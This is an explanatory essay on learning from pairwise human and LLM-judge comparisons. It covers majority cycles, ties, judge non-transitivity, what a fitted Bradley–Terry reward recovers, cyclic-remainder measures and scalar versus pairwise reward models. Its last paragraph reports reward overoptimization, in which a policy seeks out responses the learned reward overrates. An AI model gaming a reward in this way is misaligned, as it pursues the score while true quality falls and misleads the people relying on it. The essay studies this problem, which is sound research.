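Raters who compare two responses from a language model usually have to pick one, as Benavoli and colleagues note, so they cannot report that the two are incomparable. When raters can mark pairs as incomparable, an engineer who drops those pairs can at least count them, but a forced choice looks the same in the data as a clear preference.

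Some comparison forms allow a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask two language models the same question and either vote for the better one or declare a tie. They can also vote that both answers are bad. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7 per cent are ties and 17.0 per cent are "both are bad", so more than a third have no winner.

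Neither figure measures incomparability, because a voter who finds both answers bad may still think one is worse, and one who declares a tie may find the answers equally good or may be unable to decide. The share of "both are bad" votes also depends on voters' standards. That share has risen over time, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* attributes the rise to the voters, except for the part explained by changes in prompts, models and the website.

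Analysts then have to decide how to use the ties. Suppose A wins 60 votes, B wins 20 and 20 are ties. If the analyst drops the ties, the odds in favour of A are 3 to 1. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, a common treatment of Arena votes, the odds are 7 to 3. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares 30 versions of three models, two of which give ties their own probability. In the original forms of those two, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, and there is no separate category for two answers that are good in very different ways.

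### How consistent raters produce a majority cycle

Three groups of raters with the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B produce a majority cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the raters, which is the condition in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Only the B–C–A group prefers B to A, so A beats B when that group is smaller than half. For the same reason, B beats C and C beats A when the other two groups are each smaller than half. Groups of 49, 49 and 2 per cent therefore produce a cycle, just as equal groups do.

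A cycle of this kind requires disagreement on at least one pair. Because each ranking is transitive, the three majority shares sum to at most 2, so the smallest is at most two thirds.

Published figures on agreement between raters are usually averages, which are of little use for checking whether this condition holds. In 2022, the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, agreed with each other in about 73 per cent of comparisons. If the majority were the same size in every comparison, it would be about 84 per cent, and pooling consistent raters could not produce a cycle. But the average would also be 73 per cent if raters were unanimous on 46 per cent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and many cycles would then be possible.

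Real data are probably closer to the uneven case. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites Zheng and co-workers (2023), who found that language models and people disagree mostly on close pairs, where people also disagree with each other.

Pooled comparisons also contain little information about who disagrees. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and co-workers that pairwise answers cannot identify the different types of rater in a population. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. An engineer who finds a majority cycle therefore cannot tell whether it comes from groups with different rankings or from people with circular preferences, unless the three majorities, as fractions, add up to more than 2.

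### How likely majority cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often pooling raters' preferences produces a cycle, which no reward function can match. They assume that each rater strictly ranks all the responses to a prompt. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and when Liu and colleagues drew the shares of raters with each ranking at random, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle.

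The probability approaches one as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues prove this first for raters who choose among all possible rankings with equal probability, an assumption that social-choice theorists call impartial culture. For n responses and at least three raters, the chance of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁·exp(−c₂·n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A majority cycle occurs only if the raters hold one each of the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, or one each of the three reversed rankings. That accounts for 12 combinations, so if all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is one in 18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples, each with an independent one-in-18 chance, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44 per cent. With 300 responses, it is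 at least about 99.7 per cent.

Few real raters rank responses at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and a rater picks her top response with probability proportional to its weight. She then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. The theorem holds if all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, so that even the worst response has some chance of beating the best.

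In this extension, the population as a whole still has an exact reward function. The Luce model sets the probability that a rater puts A above B to A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The cycles come from asking only a few people. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters produces a majority cycle about 2.5 per cent of the time, but with enough raters the majorities almost certainly follow the weights. Under impartial culture, the population is evenly split on every pair, so any majority in a panel is due to chance in which raters were chosen.

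Real data differ from these assumptions in ways that can make cycles more or less likely. Most raters see two responses and never rank a long list. Stable groups with conflicting rankings could produce cycles that persist however many people an engineer asks. Other populations produce no cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of raters cannot produce a majority cycle if they judge options by a single quality, such as length, and each prefers options closer to her own ideal. Under the original assumptions, majority cycles are likely when a few raters judge very many responses, but that result does not give a rate for any actual dataset. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study of voters in Denmark by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that majority cycles occur in practice.

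A cycle also does not have to include the best response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, y₁ beats y₂ with 51 per cent, y₂ beats y₃ with 51 per cent and y₃ beats y₁ with 54 per cent, but a fourth response, y₄, beats all three. A reward function cannot reproduce these majorities, but it can still rank y₄ first. Under the same assumptions, the chance that some response beats all others also goes to zero as the number of responses, n, grows, but slowly. With three raters it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so having a hundred times as many responses makes it only about ten times smaller.

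### Why so few cycles have been counted

Counting cycles is simple if raters have compared every pair. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula by Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith. In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others, and in a cycle no item does. If item i wins sᵢ comparisons, it beats both others in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triples. The number of cyclic triples among n items is therefore

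T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

In the example with four responses, y₄ wins three comparisons and the others win one each, so T = 4 − 3 = 1. Liu and colleagues show that if every pair has a winner, any cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking for cycles of three is enough.

Human comparison data seldom meet these requirements. Pokharel and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains each pair with probability p, it contains all three pairs of a triple with probability p³, so a dataset with half of the pairs would have only about an eighth of the triples complete. In September 2024, Chatbot Arena covered 129 models, but according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, voters had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. If those pairs were a random selection, about 7 per cent of the triples would be complete. The true share is probably higher, since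 voters more often compared models that were on the site in the same months.

Those triples consist of models, and each majority pools votes from different people on different questions. A cycle among three models could therefore result from the mix of questions, even if nobody's judgement of the answers was circular. Each Arena vote compares only two answers to one question, so there is no third answer to complete a triple of answers.

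Other datasets exclude cycles by design. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives a comparison for every pair but forces each rater's answers to be transitive. SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, averages three annotators' scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and averages cannot form a cycle either. The common claim that human preferences over responses are cyclic is therefore based mostly on theory and on experiments with gambles.

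*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the largest recent analysis of Arena votes, tests the Bradley–Terry model's odds on 1.8 million votes rather than counting cycles. Votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and votes between different models from one company are 1.12 times as decisive. The proposed explanation is that people compare very similar models on the few details in which they differ. This does not require any cycle, since the votes mostly favour the higher-scoring model by more than expected. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard, so a single ranking seems to describe the majorities between models reasonably well, even though Bradley–Terry does not predict their size correctly.

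Cycles are easy to find when an analyst treats different measurements as votes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It takes three measures at a time from a list of six, including accuracy, running time and length of output, and counts each as a vote for the model that does better on it. In 51 subjects, at least one choice of measures and models gives a majority cycle. These cycles come from aggregation, because each measure by itself ranks the models consistently. The count is high partly because the search tries 20 sets of measures and many sets of models per subject, and one cycle is enough for a subject to be counted.

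### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Language models can compare every pair at low cost, so researchers have counted cycles in the models' verdicts directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge answers to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. For each instruction, each judge compared three models' answers in pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities.

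They counted an average between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie. A triple was non-transitive if it contained a cycle or if its ties did not fit together, for example because A tied with B and B with C, but A beat C. The researchers also repeated the count without this band, so that almost every comparison had a winner and nearly all violations were strict cycles. The table gives the percentage of instructions with a non-transitive triple:

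| Difference in quality (A and B; B and C) | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large; large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large; small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small; large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Small; small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

Most of the violations therefore involve ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts inconsistent ties as non-transitivity, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a 2026 study by Wang and co-workers in which ties caused 85 to 90 per cent of the violations. Such triples are compatible with a single score per answer, and only the strict cycles rule one out. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the judge notices only differences of 1 or more, then A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

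Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, accounts for most of the rest. When all three models were similar in quality, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 68 instructions. In 67 of these, at least one verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The verdicts were non-transitive for only one of the 217 instructions where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own criteria also cause cycles between answers of similar quality, but a single case is weak support.

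GPT-3.5-Turbo was much more sensitive to the order of the answers, which affected over 96 per cent of the instructions. Averaging the two orders often left its preference near 50 per cent, which explains its many broken ties. Its low rate of strict cycles is not evidence of good judgement, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that once the order effect cancels out, other fixed biases, such as one towards longer answers, decide the verdict.

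Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step reduced its position bias but raised the number of instructions on which its judgements were non-transitive from 68 to 153. Using a checklist without step-by-step reasoning lowered that number slightly, to 64.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, leaving none among the 1,140 triples of the 20 models. When they instead used one verdict per pair, with the answers in random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle was most likely noise, because better measurement removed it.

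In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 SummEval documents, which gives 56 triples of summaries per document. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of the triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. Across all the qualities they judged, between 33 and 67 per cent of the documents had at least one cycle. Even a low rate of cyclic triples can produce cycles in many documents, because each document has so many triples. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, about 36 per cent of documents would have at least one cycle if cycles were independent of one another.

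Gupta and Kumar describe the violations as "sparse noise". They reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles, and the resulting rankings did not consistently match human rankings better. However, the cycles were concentrated in a few documents. Some concentration is unavoidable, since a judge that ranks eight summaries consistently except for putting the worst above the best creates six cycles with that error. The most extreme document had 17 cyclic triples under Mistral-Small-3.1. Random verdicts would produce 14 on average, and the maximum is 20, so the verdicts on this document contained hardly any consistent ranking.

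*Who can we trust?* (2026) also finds that cycle rates on SummEval vary widely between judges. Judges that its statistical method rates as less reliable produce more cycles, with a correlation of about 0.90. This is consistent with cycles being noise but doesn't rule out other explanations, because a method based on a single underlying ranking would also rate a judge with stable but circular criteria as unreliable.

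Repeating the comparisons helps separate these explanations, as it does in experiments with people. Pokharel and colleagues had versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek set priorities among homeless households and emergency patients. They measured how cyclic the verdicts were within a run and how well the rankings agreed between runs. Llama was the least cyclic, but Qwen's rankings agreed best. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a judge that made up a new random ranking for every run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would agree poorly between runs. A judge with fixed circular criteria would produce the same cycles every time. To attribute a particular cycle to the judge's criteria, researchers would also have to check whether the same three cases form it again.

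Criteria may matter more on some tasks than on others. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports more intransitive verdicts for smaller models, subjective tasks, and searches that require reasoning, where a document can be relevant in several ways. A judge might then use a different kind of relevance for each pair, just as the dispatcher switches between speed and safety.

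None of the judges in Xu and colleagues' or Gupta and Kumar's experiments is a leading model today, but greater capability may not solve the problem. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Wang and co-workers found that more capable judges are not always more consistent, and in a 2025 test called SAGE, even the best models failed in about a quarter of difficult cases.

Engineers also train new judges on such verdicts. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the training data first, since changing the judge's prompt had helped little. This makes sense for cycles caused by position bias or chance. But a filter that removes every cycle would also delete those that reflect a stable conflict between criteria, much as dropping incomparable pairs deletes the evidence that some pairs can't be ranked.

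## What is lost when a scalar reward is fitted anyway

An engineer can fit Bradley–Terry scores to the options even when the comparisons contain cycles, and a small penalty on large scores ensures that the fit has exactly one solution. Since this procedure always returns a reward, getting one is no evidence that a reward can represent people's preferences.

### Scores as average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of being preferred to another option. The theorem holds regardless of why the comparisons conflict, but it assumes unlimited data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

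Suppose five raters judge three robot trips. Three of them rank the trips A–B–C, and the other two rank them B–C–A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer each trip to the others:

| Trip | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has the highest average and therefore the highest reward. With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. Under these scores, A would beat B 42 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent of the raters prefer A. An agent that maximises this reward always makes trip B.

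*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the theorem with a short proof. At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for an option must add up to its actual wins, since otherwise a change in its score would improve the fit:

Σ_b 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ_b P(a, b)

The left side grows with r(a), so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score.

B is a defensible choice, because every rater puts it first or second, while two of the five put A last. But the engineer may not know that the fitted reward reflects this compromise, and raters can exploit it. If the three who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

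Because average win rates ignore how strong preferences are, the fitted reward can also give too little weight to a minority's interests. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that advises students on university admission and can mention a grant for those with low incomes. Suppose this information lowers utility by 1 unit for the 80 per cent of students it does not concern and raises it by 20 units for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but students prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five, so an assistant trained on the fitted reward learns to leave it out.

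The fitted reward ranks options by average utility if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without some such condition, no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always recover that ranking, even from unlimited comparisons.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The five raters' data contain each pair equally often. If A–B comparisons become more common, a smaller share of B's comparisons are against C, which B always beats. When A–B comparisons are twice as common as each of the other kinds, B wins 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.6 of its comparisons, the same as A, so the two get equal rewards. If A–B comparisons become more common still, A gets the highest reward, even though the raters' preferences have not changed.

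*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda count relative to the distribution that the competing responses are drawn from. If those responses come from the language model itself, a response's reward depends on what else that model tends to write. Real data also cover few of the possible pairs, and the reward model has to generalise across prompts, so its ranking only approximates the Borda count.

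*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the fit without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. The fit finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears. It can therefore be far off for a rare pair if this makes it more accurate for common ones. If the observed probabilities follow the model exactly, the frequencies do not affect the result, as long as the comparisons connect all the options.

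Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is exact whenever the winner and loser of each comparison are drawn independently. An engineer can create such data by labelling a strong model's responses as winners and a weak model's as losers. If a response makes up 30 per cent of the strong model's output and 10 per cent of the weak model's, its score is ln 3, or about 1.1. These synthetic comparisons fit the model whatever people think of the responses, so a good fit is not evidence about human preferences.

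The choice of pairs matters for trajectories too. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for software-writing agents that compares trajectories with the same outcome and turns the verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores. The method compares every pair when there are at most four trajectories. For eight, it runs five rounds of four comparisons, modelled on Swiss-style tournaments, which takes 20 comparisons instead of 28. This saves computation, but if no set of scores fits the verdicts, the ranking can depend on which pairs were compared.

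### Measuring the cyclic remainder

An engineer can measure how much of the data the scores leave unexplained. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, represent each comparison by a number y(a, b) that is positive if people prefer a to b and changes sign if the options swap places. The margin 2P(a, b) − 1 is one such number. They then choose scores s that minimise the weighted sum of

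(s(a) − s(b) − y(a, b))²

over all pairs. The differences between the scores are the part that a ranking explains, and whatever is left over is cyclic. For the five raters, the best scores are about 0.13 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.40 for C:

| Comparison | Margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C over A | −0.2 | −0.53 | 0.33 |

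The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the margins. The remainder accounts for 31 per cent of the total here and 82 per cent for the delivery company's cycle, in which residents preferred A to B, B to C and C to A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

A remainder shows that the sizes of the margins do not add up. It does not prove that the majorities contain a cycle, since the five raters' majorities leave a remainder without one. Even a judge who always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C leaves a remainder of 11 per cent, because each margin is 1, while any set of scores makes the gap between A and C the sum of the other two gaps. An engineer who wants to test the Bradley–Terry model should use the log odds instead of the margins, because they leave no remainder if the model is exactly right. But the log odds are infinite for a unanimous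 pair such as B and C. Random error in a small sample also leaves a remainder on either scale.

Jiang and colleagues split the remainder into local and global parts. Local inconsistencies appear within groups of three options that people have compared in all three pairs. Global inconsistencies appear only around longer loops. If raters compare four trips only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A), no three trips have all been compared with each other, so any inconsistency is global.

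The distinction between local and global inconsistency helps an engineer decide how far to trust a ranking. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, people disagree about how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and how to order caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistencies are then mostly local, so the ranking is reliable for options far apart in it but not for those close together. If a large part of the inconsistency were global, it would cast doubt on the whole ranking.

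The calculation is an ordinary least-squares problem, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is NP-hard. If every pair has the same weight, the scores give the same order as the Borda count, but the method also works when some pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and stress that cycles can be a real feature of the data rather than noise.

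### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

The cyclic remainder measures how well any score could fit the comparisons. An engineer who already has a reward function needs to know how well that particular reward agrees with a person's judgements. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It applies a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b, to the pairs of trajectories that the person has compared:

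(agree − disagree) / √((agree + disagree + reward ties) × (agree + disagree + human ties))

"Agree" is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and "disagree" is the number they rank in the opposite order. "Reward ties" are pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and "human ties" are pairs that only the person ranks as equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

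Suppose the dispatcher ranks the routes Park, Canal, Road, Market, and the engineer tries three values of c, the penalty per crossing in the robot's earlier reward function:

| c | Agree | Disagree | Reward ties | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coefficient does not require a known correct reward or a trained agent. It stays the same if the engineer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds the kind of extra reward that leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, as long as the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. Because it is based on the whole ranking, it can distinguish two rewards that have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently.

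Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated task for which earlier practitioners had struggled to design good rewards. When they saw the coefficient as well as the reward functions, their reported mental workload was lower by a factor of 1.5, and they picked a reward that produced a well-performing policy 41 per cent more often than when they saw the reward functions alone. Most of them (82 per cent) preferred having the coefficient. These differences were statistically significant, but 11 people and one small task are limited evidence for larger projects.

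A high coefficient also does not show that a reward represents someone's preferences. If the dispatcher ranks Market last but does not rank the other routes against each other, only three comparisons count, and all three rewards in the table score 1, although they disagree about the other routes. Muslimani and colleagues also assume that the person's ranking is transitive. If a person's three judgements form a cycle, no reward can score above 1/3, because any ranking agrees with at most two of them.

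### How much welfare a scalar can lose

A reward can disagree with many comparisons and still lead to behaviour that people like. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by comparing average utilities. Each user in their model gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the utilities multiplied by β, so a higher β makes choices follow utilities more closely. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. The table shows how the distortion grows with β when data is unlimited:

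| Setting | Scalar reward | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can change freely | Between about β and a multiple of β² | About β/2 |
| Policy must stay close to a reference policy | At least exponential in β | About β/2 |
| As above, and the two responses in a pair are not independent draws | No limit | About β/2 |

If users choose the worst possible response over the best one 1 per cent of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.60. Nash learning then achieves at least 1/2.34 of the highest average utility. No method can guarantee more when each user makes one comparison and there are many responses. Fitting a scalar reward guarantees only the square of Nash learning's fraction, about 1/5.5, and only if the policy can change freely.

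The factor 2.34 is the ratio of the logistic curve's slope at a tie to its average slope between a tie and the largest possible difference in utility. A win can therefore reflect many users with weak preferences or fewer users with strong ones. A Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, which limits how much worse it can be. The proof for a scalar reward has to compare the chosen response with a typical one and then with the best one, so it uses the factor twice.

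An example adapted from Gölz and colleagues shows how a limit on the policy makes the loss larger. Let β be 4.60:

| Response | Utility for 95% of users | Utility for 5% of users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

X beats Y in about 70 per cent of comparisons. But Y beats Z about 6 per cent of the time and X beats Z about 5 per cent, because the small group strongly prefers Y. If X and Y are compared with Z a hundred times as often as with each other, the fitted reward is higher for Y than for X. This does no harm if the policy can choose Z. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z, and the trained policy has to stay close to it, the trained policy is effectively choosing between X and Y. The reward then steers it towards Y, whose average utility is only about a quarter of X's.

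These are worst cases and don't estimate what happens in practice. The exponential loss requires a large mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match. They suspect a similar problem in Chatbot Arena, which fits Bradley–Terry scores and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

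The bounds also do not measure the loss from ignoring cycles in one person's preferences, since every user in the model has a utility function. The loss they measure comes from fitting a single reward to people who disagree.

### Experiments with scalar and pairwise models

Experiments on real systems seldom change only the preference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* sorts training methods by the preference model they assume, how they keep the policy close to a reference, and whether they generate new responses during training or use a fixed set of comparisons. The last choice can greatly affect results. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which generates new responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually learns from a fixed set, both assume the Bradley–Terry model, but the survey cites experiments in which PPO does better when the comparisons lack variety. A self-play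 method that generates new responses could outperform DPO for the same reason, even if nobody's preferences were cyclic.

The same problem affects control tasks. Swamy and colleagues reported in 2024 that self-play learned simulated control tasks more efficiently than methods that fit a reward model. In some of their tests, a hidden reward generated the preferences, so cycles cannot explain the gain there. Part of it may come from avoiding the errors of a separately learned reward model. The preferences in their four-legged robot task did contain a cycle, but the researchers had built it in.

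*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* provides a more recent comparison for language models. Its hybrid model, which combines a score with a cyclic part, did better on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than both a Bradley–Terry model and the purely vector-based model of Zhang and colleagues. The improvement was 1.23 per cent, for example, with the small language model Gemma-2B-it as the base, and it was particularly clear in the section of the test on ties.

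This is weak evidence that cycles matter, because a scalar can represent a tie by giving two responses the same score. In the rest of the benchmark, a model picks the best of several responses, which a scalar reward also allows. Cycles might still help explain the gain indirectly, if the cyclic part fitted conflicting training comparisons that would otherwise have distorted the scores. But the hybrid also produces more numbers per response and adjusts the strength of the cyclic part for each prompt, so it may do better simply because it is more flexible.

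The researchers then used the hybrid to train a language model with a new self-play method, which starts with the score and gradually adds the cyclic part. At its best, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard. Both were higher than the win rates from an existing self-play method with either of the other preference models. However, the training schedule differed as well as the preference model.

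Both benchmarks also measure wins against a fixed competitor, so a policy gains nothing by being hard to beat in general. A scalar could represent such a score perfectly. On synthetic data that mixed a ranking with cycles, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than the vector model. This shows that the hybrid has an advantage when cycles are present, but not that cycles cause the gains on ordinary data.

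A clearer loss from using a single score appears when comparisons follow different objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, and tested how often each model gave a harmful response a higher score than a safe one. The prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to make a language model produce harmful answers. The last row shows a model that estimates a distribution of utilities for each response and judges the response by a value near the bottom of that distribution:

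| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model roughly halves the rate of harmful choices compared with a single score, but its accuracy is two percentage points lower. It does not need labels showing which objective the raters used for each pair. The distributions also reveal the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In another version of the model, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the combined data. The 2023 experiment tests reward models instead of finished assistants, but it isolates the effect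 better than most because the researchers know which objectives they mixed.

Replacing the scalar with a pairwise model would not necessarily solve this problem, because standard Nash learning also averages over raters and prompts. Horwitz and colleagues report that a version of Nash learning that gives more weight to bad outcomes improved safety without a statistically significant drop in win rate. Both versions were pairwise, so the improvement came from the different treatment of risk and not from representing cyclic preferences.

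The published gains of pairwise methods are real, but they could have several causes. To show that the gains come from representing cycles, an experiment would have to keep the data, model size and training method the same and change only whether the preference model can represent cycles. The improvement would also have to appear on comparisons that form the same cycle when people repeat them.

### The case for fitting a scalar anyway

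Training a Bradley–Terry reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the model for this simplicity and treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process that includes fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values. An engineer can score each response once, store the score and later compare it with the score of any other response to the same prompt. Models that read two responses together lack this advantage, but it is much smaller over vector and hybrid models, which also need only one run per response.

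A scalar reward also gives the agent a fixed target. An engineer can check this reward before training, for example with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and look for trajectories it ranks wrongly. In self-play the target changes during training, so it is harder to tell whether the agent is improving or only moving around a cycle.

A single ranking is often accurate enough. It matches average utility when disagreements affect all options alike, and it captures most of the pattern in the comparisons when the cyclic remainder is small. If the inconsistencies are mostly local, the reward can still separate good trajectories from bad ones, which may be all the agent needs early in training.

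A reward that is accurate on a fixed set of comparisons can still lead to bad behaviour, because an agent that maximises the reward seeks out cases where it is too high. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a common pattern in which the learned reward keeps rising as the policy moves away from its reference, while the true quality peaks and then falls. Any learned judge, including a pairwise one, has this problem, so engineers have reason to collect new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes. They should also record the pairs that raters declined to rank, because the fitted reward will rank those pairs anyway.
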